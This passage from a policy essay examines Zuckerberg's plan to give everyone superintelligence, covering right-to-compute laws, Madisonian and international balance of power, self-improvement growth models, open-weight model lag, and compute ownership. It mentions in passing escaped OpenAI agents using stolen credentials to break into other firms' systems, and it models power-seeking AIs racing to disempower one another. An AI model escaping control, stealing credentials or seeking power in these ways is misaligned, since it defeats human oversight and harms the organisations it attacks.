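So far, people in Montana have used the act to argue about data centre buildings. In October 2026, the city of Missoula widened its definition of a data centre to keep such facilities from expanding. CubCloud AI, a local firm, then sued. Its chief executive told MTPR that he was happy for the city to regulate large data centres strictly but that his was nothing like them (*Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*, 2026). The firm has 18 employees and an 850-square-foot data centre, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026). The Goldwater Institute, an advocacy group from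 Arizona, represents the plaintiffs, who hope to set a precedent for other states. The city replies that the act does not let data centre companies locate wherever they like.

The case is a fair test of narrow tailoring. If Missoula is worried about noise and power use, a court may ask why it did not regulate them directly, or exempt facilities the size of a flat.

The act also shows that a heavy burden of proof can leave a small government unsure of its powers. After a company proposed a data centre on 5,000 acres at Broadview, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require a vote on such projects. The chair of the county commission said, "We don't know what we have the power to do" (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*). Commissioners have since drafted a letter asking legislators to clarify the act (KTVQ, *Yellowstone County commissioners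 make move to gain more control over data centers*). Lawyers for Missoula County think the act probably rules out an outright ban but allows zoning rules on matters such as noise and water use (Kidston, *Missoula County accepts report in pursuit of data center regulations*).

Advocates have had less success elsewhere. In March 2026, New Hampshire's House of Representatives passed a bill with Montana's test, but the Senate sent it for further study in May and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). South Carolina's version went to a House committee in January (South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025)) and did not advance further.

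Ohio's bill has come out of committee, but the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page shows no vote by the full House. The bill will lapse if it is not law by 31 December 2026, when the legislative session ends. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would require a restriction to be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling governmental interest". It would protect the development and deployment of computing resources as well as their use. But it would bind only state agencies and local governments, and its definition of an agency excludes the legislature, which could still pass any restriction.

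A much narrower Arizona law from 2025 stops cities and counties from restricting lawful computing at home (Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2342*). In June 2026, the state's governor vetoed another bill, on state rules for AI and computing, calling it redundant and a barrier to responsible adoption, according to the Arizona Senate's *H.B. 2592* (2026) summary.

### Being free to use a tool and being given one

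Even a strong right to compute would not give everyone superintelligence. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished between a liberty, where a person has no duty to refrain from something, and a claim, where someone else owes that person something. Freedom of the press lets people publish a newspaper, and the government may not stop them, but nobody has to buy them a printing press.

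Locke, Mill and the Montana legislature all defend freedom from interference. That is enough to protect someone who wants to run an open-weight model on their own computer. It gives less protection to someone who wants to use a closed model, because the developer is also free to choose its customers. If Anthropic refuses to sell someone access, then, like a locksmith who declines a job, it has not restricted that person's liberty in Locke's sense.

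Zuckerberg's safety argument requires more than freedom from interference, because his balance of power works only if people have superintelligence. Someone would have to supply those who cannot afford it. Meta has promised free agents, but that is a business plan it can change. Guaranteeing the supply would require a public programme or a legal duty on companies, and many people who favour the presumption of liberty would dislike both.

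Brandtzaeg (2026), in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, adds that equal access would not mean equal power, because the companies that own the data centres would still decide which models exist, what they cost and how they behave. In his view, some decisions about AI should be made through democratic deliberation rather than left to billions of individual choices. That is a reasonable objection to treating access as purely a matter of individual rights. But voters can also be wrong about what a minority should be allowed to do, which is why liberal democracies have rights.

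### Licences and bystanders

Liberal states already require permission for some dangerous activities. In the United States, people generally need a federal licence or permit to buy commercial explosives, and a pilot's certificate to fly an ordinary aeroplane. Scientists must pass an FBI security assessment before working with the most dangerous pathogens. Few people think these rules have ended liberal democracy, so the presumption of liberty must be compatible with requiring permission for some dangerous activities.

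Some supporters of the right to compute disagree, at least about software. In *right to compute explained*, Barkley and Chinault say a government infringes the right if it makes a start-up pass a vague licensing process simply because its product uses advanced AI, or makes a family get special approval to run a powerful system at home. They want governments to regulate harmful conduct rather than computing capacity, since fraud and sabotage are illegal whatever tools people use.

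For most crimes, it is sensible to punish people after the harm is done. The police can arrest a fraudster after the fraud, the court can order compensation, and the prospect of prison deters others. None of that helps much when the attacker expects to die or when nobody could compensate the victims. This is why governments control possession of the smallpox virus as well as punishing people for spreading it.

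Existing licences suggest a limit, though, because they apply to particular substances, machines and activities. A government that required a licence for every capable model would restrict tutoring and tax advice because of a danger in virology. The identity checks described above are closer to existing practice because they apply to one capability.

The people whom an attack would hurt also have rights. Unlike a mountaineer, who accepts the danger of climbing, a passenger at an airport has not agreed to be endangered by a stranger's experiment with viruses. Most societies let drivers endanger people who have not agreed to it, because the risk to any one person is small, nearly everyone gains from roads, and insurance can pay for much of the damage. Insurance could not cover much of the damage from mass death, and the risk to each person may not be small.

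A user who puts others in danger therefore interferes with them, as the regulator does with the user. The regulator still has to show that the danger exists, but the bystanders' interests should count as rights, not merely as a public benefit that might excuse limiting someone else's rights.

### Who decides, and whether to wait for harm

The phrase "truly required" leaves open who decides. Locke thought people needed a known and impartial judge, because nobody should judge their own case. A developer that earns money from releasing a model is not impartial, and neither is a government that wants the best models for itself. Courts are more independent, but they are slow and have little expertise in virology.

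The presumption of liberty also creates a problem of evidence, because it puts the burden of proof on the government while the developer knows most about its model. If the developer can keep its tests private, or avoid doing any, it benefits because the government may lack the evidence to justify a restriction. One solution is to require the developer to test its model and disclose the results, while the government still has to use those results to justify any restriction. That would place some obligations on developers without presuming that ordinary users are dangerous.

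Zuckerberg would wait for examples of harm before changing his approach to biological risk, but the first example might be a pandemic. The liberal tradition allows him to change it sooner.

Mill allowed society to act on a "definite risk" of harm, before the harm occurs, and Feinberg explained how to weigh such risks. A worse harm can justify a restriction even if it is less likely, but society should accept more risk from a more useful activity. The formula for the virology checks roughly follows this reasoning.

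American legal history shows the danger of weighing rights against a grave but improbable harm. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court weighed the gravity of a violent overthrow of the government, discounted by its improbability, against the restriction on free speech. An overthrow was so grave that its improbability hardly mattered, and the Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court adopted a much stricter rule. The government may now punish people for advocating crime only if they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed.

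Imminence would be a poor standard for virology, since the time to intervene is long before anyone is infected. But the *Dennis* case shows why describing a catastrophe and giving it a small probability is not enough. Regulators should have to name the capability, explain how it leads to harm, and test whether the model has it. Montana's phrase "demonstrably necessary" could be read as requiring this, because a good experiment can demonstrate a danger before anyone dies from it.

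Needless restrictions can also do harm that lifting them later won't undo, such as when a patient dies while a researcher waits for approval. The case for restricting something early is strongest when the restriction is narrow and easy to lift, and the harm it would prevent is widespread and hard to reverse.

### Emergency powers and general-purpose tools

Defenders of Zuckerberg's position can object that governments rarely lift restrictions, even when doing so is easy. Egypt declared a state of emergency after President Anwar Sadat was assassinated in 1981 and kept it until 2012. The national emergency that US President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than four decades later. Officials take the blame if they let a restriction lapse and something goes wrong, but hardly anyone blames them for inventions that the restriction prevented.

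This is a good reason to give every restriction an expiry date, so that it lapses unless the government can justify it again. Expiry dates are not a complete solution. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave several surveillance powers expiry dates and then repeatedly extended them, although some lapsed in 2020. A restriction on AI could also end when evidence shows that it no longer protects anyone, for example because open-weight models offer the same help.

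Another defence is that a general-purpose AI is more like speech or printing than a weapon. Barkley and Chinault place computing in a tradition, from the printing press to the personal computer, of people experimenting without first asking the state. They consider encryption an even better example. In the early 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. It had relaxed the rules by 2000, and the same kind of software now protects online banking and private messages. Officials were right that criminals would use it, but a policy based only on that danger would have left everyone else less secure.

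The comparison with speech works well when a model explains, argues or drafts. A government that decides which political or moral questions a model may answer comes very close to censorship and should face the same resistance. The comparison is weaker when an agent acts. OpenAI's escaped agents used stolen credentials to enter other companies' systems, which would not count as speech if a person did it. Detailed laboratory guidance falls somewhere in between, because it consists of words but gives an attacker practical help.

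Mill drew a similar line. He wrote that people should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The difference is how directly the words lead to harm. Applied to AI, his distinction would leave most uses of a very capable model free and put the burden on the government to identify the few that lead too directly to harm, such as step-by-step help with a dangerous virus.

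## What a balance of power is and what keeps it stable

A right protects people only if somebody can enforce it. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech, press and assembly, yet in 1937 and 1938 Stalin's police shot about 680,000 people. No court, party or newspaper was strong enough to make the police obey the constitution. A balance of power is one remedy, because it leaves other people strong enough to resist whoever breaks the rules.

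A balance of power depends on who can stop whom. Unlike a right, which limits what others may do to even the weakest person, it can last while the strong abuse the weak. In 1772, Prussia, Austria and Russia each took part of Poland, partly to keep any one of them from gaining an advantage over the other two. They stayed in balance, and by 1795 they had divided up the whole country. Several companies or states with superintelligence could likewise restrain one another and still mistreat everyone without it. This is one reason to want individuals to have superintelligence too, as Zuckerberg does.

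### Offices that check one another under one law

Zuckerberg takes democratic government as his model. In two essays of 1788, James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US constitution, explained how the branches of such a government can check each other's power. In the first, *The Federalist 48*, he warned against relying on "parchment barriers", meaning written limits on each branch.

Virginia's constitution separated the legislature, the executive and the courts on paper, but the governor and the judges depended on the legislature for their pay. Madison quoted Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, who complained that the legislature had decided many cases that belonged to the courts. In Pennsylvania, an official council found that the legislature had violated the right to trial by jury and had sometimes changed judges' salaries. Jefferson did not think power was safer with a whole assembly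 than with one person. "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one," he wrote. By the same reasoning, knowing how many companies or people have superintelligence is not enough to know whether any of them can stop the others.

Madison's remedy in *The Federalist 51* was to give the people who run each office both the means and a personal motive to resist the other offices. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. The veto, for example, lets a president defend the presidency against Congress, and a president who enjoys the job's powers will want to do so.

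Madison thought the branches of government could not be equally strong because the legislature dominates in a republic. He therefore wanted to split it into two houses, elect them in different ways and strengthen the executive. He also relied on the variety of interests in a large country, where one group will rarely find enough allies to oppress everyone else. Zuckerberg hopes for something similar, with billions of people whose agents pursue different goals.

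But the contests Madison described take place under shared laws, inside a state with a near-monopoly of force. He wrote that the founders of a government must first enable it to control the governed, and then oblige it to control itself. A senator who loses a vote does not need an army to be safe from the winners. Citizens do not have to match one another's weapons, because the police should protect weaker citizens.

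Dean Ball, who named his essay on AI and concentrated power after Madison's phrase, points out that the founders feared such concentration but did not want to scatter power as widely as possible. They borrowed from Newton's physics the image of moons orbiting planets and planets orbiting a sun. The sun contains more than 99% of the solar system's mass, so the image suits a strong state that others hold in check better than it suits a society of equals.

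Ball thinks the balance is wrong if any malicious individual can easily do great harm to thousands or millions of people, or if individuals lack broad access to the tools they use to express their freedom. He would therefore accept collective action against a class of serious risks kept as narrow as possible, and he wants people to be able to trace an AI's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organisation. Ball and Zuckerberg use similar terms, but Ball expects a balance to need new institutions, while Zuckerberg expects much of it to arise naturally once everyone has an agent.

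### Rivals without an umpire

No higher authority polices states. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that each state must therefore look after its own safety. When a rival grows too strong, states build up their arms or find allies, and a balance tends to form even if each would rather dominate. Deterrence then restrains them, because each expects to lose more than it would gain by attacking.

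Such a balance can be dangerous even among states that only want to be safe. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, explained in a 1978 article on the security dilemma that one state's defences may look to its neighbour like preparations for an attack, so the neighbour arms as well, and both end up less secure. Jervis thought the problem was worst where attacking is easier than defending and where nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI models that find software flaws are hard to classify as either, because a ministry could use the same model to repair its own network or to break into another country's.

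The kind of balance needed to keep superintelligence safe depends on whether a state can still enforce its laws. Two Californian companies with equally good models can sue each other, and the courts can restrain both. The United States and China cannot settle a serious conflict that way. If a company or an AI became stronger than its own government, those around it could no longer rely on the courts and would have to deter it as they would a foreign power.

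### Conditions for a stable balance

A balance of power is more stable if the parties have comparable strength, can see one another's moves, have time to respond, and cannot win with a first strike. It is uncertain whether any of these conditions would hold with superintelligence.

Two sides can be comparable in strength without being equal. France had a few hundred nuclear warheads during the Cold War and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands, but the French force could destroy enough cities to make attacking France not worth the losses. It is harder to know how much strength is enough with AI, since two firms with the same model are unequal if one can run a hundred times as many copies.

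A modest technical improvement can also bring a large jump in ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported how well the company's models predict unseen data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. A later model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki stressed that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A rival with a slightly worse score might therefore be far behind in the field that decides a conflict. Rivals' scores are also difficult to compare, because different training data and ways of splitting up text produce different scores, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

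Missiles were easier for rivals to monitor than AI is. The superpowers could count each other's silos by satellite, and in 1972 they agreed not to interfere with those satellites. A satellite can find a large data centre but cannot reveal the capabilities of the models inside. In 2026, Anthropic let the evaluation group METR examine its internal data for about 11 weeks. METR concluded that the company's public risk report had understated how much its progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

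Anthropic then redacted parts of METR's own report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up risked showing others how to go faster. A state can reveal how many missiles it has without teaching its rivals to build them, but evidence of an AI company's strength may also help its rivals catch up, which gives the company a reason to hide it.

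As for time to respond, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein have modelled a contest between two power-seeking AIs, one of which starts later. An attack permanently disempowers the second AI unless it has already completed a defence. The first AI wins if

*attack time < lag + defence time*

If the second AI starts 90 days later and needs 5 days to prepare its defence, the first AI has 95 days to prepare an attack. An attack that takes 10 days to prepare will therefore succeed, while one that takes 120 days will fail. For someone who expects the lag to last months, and attack and defence to take days, one sample calculation gives at least a 92% chance that a single AI wins.

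The result depends on the strong assumptions that the leader always attacks as soon as it can, the two AIs cannot bargain, and nobody else defends the second one. In reality, governments and companies can prepare before any such AI exists, for example by keeping backups offline. Defences that worked against a superintelligent attacker would make the lag much less important, but nobody has been able to test such defences.

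If whoever strikes first will win, each side has to worry that the other is about to strike, and that fear can start a war nobody wants. The nuclear powers reduced this danger by putting missiles on submarines, which an attacker could not all find and destroy at once. The AI equivalent of a first strike might be a cyberattack that shuts down a rival's data centres. A company can hide copies of its model in many places, but the copies are useless without computers to run them, and large data centres are hard to hide. So it may be easier to protect a superintelligence from deletion than to keep it running during an attack.

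### The nuclear precedent

Both sides of the dispute can find support in the history of nuclear weapons. The economist Kaushik Basu notes in Mint that atomic bombs have been used in war only while the United States had a monopoly on them. He argues that restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and a few other countries had the bomb, and he thinks the same logic may apply to AI.

One war is weak evidence, though. The United States kept its nuclear monopoly for four years after bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki and did not use the bomb again, even when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The balance that followed also depended partly on luck. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly indicated that five American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged within minutes that it was a false alarm.

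Few states take part in this balance, since only nine have nuclear weapons. Almost all the others have promised not to acquire them, under a treaty that opened for signature in 1968, and international inspectors check their nuclear plants. Keeping a dangerous capability out of most hands in this way is called nonproliferation. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. The treaty and American promises to defend allies that went without nuclear weapons probably helped prevent this.

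Waltz thought governments worried too much about nuclear proliferation. In 1981 he argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons to more states would make war between them less likely, because even reckless rulers want to survive. Scott Sagan replied that military organisations have accidents, and that some officers favour attacking before a rival is ready. But Waltz was only defending the spread of weapons to states. A state has territory that its victim can strike back at, and others can usually tell where a missile came from. Deterrence doesn't work against someone who secretly releases a virus, because the victims don't know whom to strike back at.

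Nuclear history therefore supports a balance among a few powers much better than it supports giving everyone the means of mass destruction. It also shows the risk to countries without such weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had well over a thousand strategic warheads on its soil, although Moscow controlled their launch. Ukraine gave them up after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders. That written promise did not stop Russia from seizing Crimea in 2014 or launching a full-scale invasion in 2022.

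The comparison with nuclear weapons works less well for economics and enforcement. A country without warheads can still have a modern economy, but a country without superintelligence might depend on others for its medicines and software as well as its defence. It would also be harder to keep countries from getting superintelligence. Enriching uranium takes a large plant that inspectors can visit, while one version of Kimi K3's weights would fit on a single hard drive, at about 1.56 terabytes according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

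### How a small lead can grow

The nuclear balance lasted partly because an extra thousand warheads did not help a country build the next thousand any faster. AI may be different, because a better AI can help with the research that improves it. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Buterin argued that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. His worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100, because whoever makes it first could quickly find all the other improvements too.

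Suppose the leading AI's capability starts at 1.1 and the follower's at 1.0. If capability *x* grows in proportion to its current level (*dx/dt = kx*), both grow by the same percentage in any period. When the follower reaches 100, the leader is at 110, so the lead is still 10%.

Now suppose growth is proportional to the square of capability:

*dx/dt = x²*, which gives *x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)*

Here *x₀* is the starting level. A more capable AI then grows by a larger percentage as well as by a larger amount, so the ratio between the two rises:

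| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Ratio if the follower also copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.83 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 | 1.10 |

The last column includes the spread of ideas. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and companies train their models on the outputs of other companies' models. Suppose the follower, *y*, copies the leader's advantage at a steady rate, so that *dy/dt = y² + 5(x − y)*. The percentage gap then shrinks as long as the copying rate of 5 is higher than the follower's own growth rate, which in this example equals *y*. Copying nearly eliminates the lead by time 0.8, but the gap widens again once *y* passes 5. The lead is back to 10% at time 0.9 and reaches 21% at 0.905. With proportional growth, copying at any steady rate eventually closes the gap.

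Taken literally, the formula makes the leader infinitely capable at about time 0.91, which is impossible. Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the infinity comes largely from treating self-improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI has to design, train and test its successor, and each round takes time. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it reaches infinity only if the length of each round shrinks towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

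With this correction, the leader still pulls ahead, but more slowly. If each AI adds the square of its capability once per round, the leader in the example is about 6 times as capable as the follower after five rounds. Ord himself warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Nobody knows which curve real AI research will follow. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) find it likely that software improves fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If so, AIs that could do all the research might produce dramatically better AIs within months, without more computers. The two main obstacles they examine are the fixed stock of computers, which limits how many experiments AIs can run at once, and the time it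 takes to train each new generation.

Diminishing returns would help the follower. If growth depended on the square root of capability, for example, the leader's 10% advantage would fall below 2% by time 10. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) similarly argues that models with small computing budgets are becoming more capable, so governments should rethink strategies that assume only a few rich organisations matter.

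These ratios also depend on how people measure capability. Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their progress looks linear in Elo points, the standard chess rating, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. For a balance of power, the odds of winning a conflict matter more than a rating like Elo, and no benchmark measures those odds directly.

### Zuckerberg's remedy for self-improving AI

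Zuckerberg accepts that self-improvement could destroy the balance he wants. In his August essay, he writes that a self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. With that advantage, it could outweigh everyone else combined while running on about 1% of the world's computing power.

One solution he considers is that several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time, so that their systems could check one another, but he doubts anyone can count on those systems to be benevolent. He prefers that Meta, other labs and cloud companies build so much computing capacity that they can keep up in self-improvement while committing "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

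A majority of the computers may not be a majority of the intelligence. Suppose companies reserve 90% of their computing capacity for people and give 10% to a self-improving AI. If that AI becomes 100 times as efficient and keeps the improvement to itself, it has about 11 times as much effective capacity as everyone else. If its owner immediately gives the improvement to all users, people keep their 90% share. Whether reserving capacity for people works therefore depends on how fast improvements spread, which is up to whoever controls the AI and its data centres.

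Zuckerberg's view of competition makes fast sharing seem less likely. He writes that rivals copy innovations within months, which helps the balance, but also that a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable". A company that believes this has a reason to delay sharing its best improvements. Zuckerberg also thinks labs that hold back will fall behind, which gives such a company a reason to use more computing power for self-improvement than it agreed to. Others would have to inspect its data centres to find out whether it had done so.

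His claim that an AI improving itself directs its own goals "by definition" is also too strong, because people can set the research questions, review the results and decide what to train next, as they still did at Anthropic in October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. While people are still in charge, they can decide whether to share an improvement, but if they hand the research over completely, the balance will depend on what the AI does with its lead.

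### The gap between leaders and followers in late 2026

The lag between the best closed models and the best models with downloadable weights shows how quickly the strongest capabilities spread beyond the companies that develop them. Several groups have estimated this lag in months. The machine learning engineer Sebastian Raschka uses a fixed index of general capability, and his figures are reported in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The research group Epoch AI publishes separate estimates for general and cybersecurity abilities on its *Open-weight models* page. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cybersecurity abilities, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has compared the length of the tasks that models can complete.

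| Estimate | Date in 2026 | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | July | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

These figures do not show the leader's advantage growing rapidly. The cybersecurity lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured earlier. Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew only from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Raschka found that most of the major open-weight models he examined were two to six months behind at release.

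But the gap in capability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. In the example of squared growth without copying, the follower always reaches each level 0.09 units of time after the leader, yet the leader's capability goes from 1.1 times the follower's at the start to 11 times near the end. Mowshowitz made the same point in *On Kimi K3* when that model appeared in July. Its lag was shorter than that of earlier open models, but "the months are denser now", he wrote.

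In a report of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). At that pace, a three-month lag contains as much progress as a six-month lag did before. METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, so the equivalent could be anywhere from about four to nine months.

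METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that estimate. This is some evidence of the feedback Buterin worries about. However, a doubling is still far from the later rows of the squared-growth table, and one company's speed-up over one year is not enough to show which curve it is on. METR found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

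The public lag also leaves out models that companies have not released. The Indian Express reports that METR based its estimate partly on three such models at Anthropic, one of which had finished training in July. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is hard to see in public models alone. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, and open-weight developers match it three months after that, outsiders are six months behind. Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario is one where labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, and the measurements support his concern on this point.

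Anyone who has a model's weights also needs the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's setup for running Kimi K3 lists at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on a general index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. A state or a large company could use the strongest open model to restrain a rival, but most individuals would have to rent it or use a weaker one.

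The leaders' advantage may also be smaller than it looks. METR acknowledged that its index covers tasks with easily checked answers and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in messy real work than benchmarks suggest, and that OpenAI's figures grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than prominent forecasts implied. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the recent gains in its models' predictions mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

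Tracking both the lag in months and the gap in capability would be a better test than tracking the lag alone. In May, Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind closed ones, or eight points on its index. If a four-month lag later amounted to sixteen points, the leaders would be pulling away even though the lag had not changed.

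## The difference between using a superintelligence and controlling it

Most ordinary users would rely on a superintelligence that somebody else runs and could change or take away, so the lag between open and closed models is a poor measure of their position. In his essay, Zuckerberg promises people an agent much more firmly than he promises them control over it.

### Five layers of control

A person can ask a model for help without being able to copy it. They can have a copy but no chips to run it on, or run it without being able to build a better one. Someone else may also have the authority to stop them from doing any of this.

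| Layer | What its holder can do | Who holds it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Give a model tasks, within its provider's limits | Around a billion people through OpenAI alone |
| Weights | Copy a model, modify it and keep it | The developer of a closed model; anyone, for an open-weight model |
| Compute (computing power) | Run models quickly and in large numbers | Mostly five American companies |
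| Training a successor | Decide what the next model can do | A small number of American and Chinese developers |
| Authority over the rules | Decide who may do any of these things | Company executives and directors, and governments |

In his essay on the balance of power, Buterin distinguishes between spreading the ability to use a product and spreading the ability to modify it. Billions of people use smartphones whose operating systems only Apple or Google can change in any important way. He worries that companies can now sell a technology everywhere while keeping control of it, which makes it harder for others to catch up with the leader.

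A small firm can modify an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further so that it behaves differently. But building a better model from scratch takes far more chips, as well as data and expertise that developers rarely make public.

### Who owns the computers

According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Its data do not cover every owner.

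Owning chips is different from using them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 |

These figures are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. A developer with 1 million could do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at the same time, and few others could come close to that.

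OpenAI and Anthropic control access to the best closed models, but they own very little of this hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Anthropic can close a customer's account, but it rents many of its own chips from Google, which sells a competing model. Contracts limit what Google can do to Anthropic. Anthropic also has leverage over Google that an ordinary user doesn't have over Anthropic, because Google would lose a very large customer if it abused its position.

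Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes, however, that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Much of that other compute runs advertising and similar systems, or serves cloud customers, who could use it to run open-weight models. But the same five companies own most of those chips too.

In September 2026, Zuckerberg said that most of Meta's compute went to its users and only a minority to improving its internal systems, and he suggested that other developers could promise the same (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). This split matters for the balance of power he wants, but it gives users only what the top row of the first table describes. They choose the tasks, while Meta decides how many chips they get and could give them fewer next year.

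### Goertzel's company town

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel shares the aim of Zuckerberg's plan but has made one of the sharpest criticisms of it. As Shapira explains in *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*, Goertzel has long argued that AI with human-level general abilities is more likely to benefit humanity if people develop it openly and without central control. He founded SingularityNET, a decentralised network for AI services, so he has a stake in a decentralised alternative to Zuckerberg's plan.

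Goertzel answered Zuckerberg on the day the essay appeared. According to an AI-assisted summary of the responses (Shimabukuro, 2026), he argued that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system itself. He used the phrase "home ownership in a company town" for an arrangement in which every personal agent runs on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licences, because Meta would be distributing access but keeping the power.

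The best-known American company town was Pullman, near Chicago, where a maker of railway carriages owned both the factory and the houses. In the depression that began in 1893, the company cut its workers' wages but not their rents. The residents were roughly equal to one another, but that did not help them against the company.

If a landlord and a tenant both have a Meta agent, each agent can find the mistakes in the other side's case. Meta has little interest in who wins, so the agents may well make the dispute fairer. But if residents oppose a data centre that Meta plans to build in their town, and ask their Meta agents to find weaknesses in the planning application, they are depending on their opponent for advice. Zuckerberg says that people with superintelligence will check the power of businesses, but his plan leaves them least able to check Meta.

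He also wants several frontier developers whose models have different values, which partly solves this problem because the residents could ask Claude or an open-weight model instead. That works as long as they have a good alternative and know when to use it, so his argument depends on competition between providers as well as an agent for every person.

The same problem looks worse from outside the United States. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the Singapore-based researchers Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt argue that giving people AI through one corporation can let them do more while also strengthening the corporation. They compare Zuckerberg's plan with his defence in 2015 of subsidised Facebook access in developing countries, from which they think Facebook gained most. In Myanmar, UN investigators later documented the platform's role in spreading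 hate speech. Trajano and Luyt argue that a company that expands quickly and moderates poorly can create conditions in which harm spreads, though they do not claim that subsidised access caused the violence in Myanmar.

They add that access in South-East Asia will depend on who controls chips, energy and data centres, and that a widely available model may still reflect the languages and priorities of the countries that built it. They cite SEA-LION, a family of models that Singapore developed around the region's languages, as a more local approach. A country with its own model has an alternative if Meta changes its terms, and some protection against the US government, which already restricts exports of advanced chips. Unlike Americans, people in Manila or Yangon cannot vote for the politicians who regulate Meta.

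### Domination without interference

Goertzel's objection applies even if Meta treats its users well. The philosopher Philip Pettit explained why in *Republicanism* (1997), where he argued that a person can be unfree although nobody interferes with them. On his account, one party dominates another to the extent that three things are true:

1. It is able to interfere with the other party.
2. It can do so arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces it to take the other party's interests and opinions into account.
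3. The interference would affect choices that the other party could otherwise make.

Pettit later illustrated this with Nora, from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband lets her do almost anything she likes, but nineteenth-century law and custom would let him forbid nearly all of it. Pettit thinks she is not free, because she always acts with her husband's permission.

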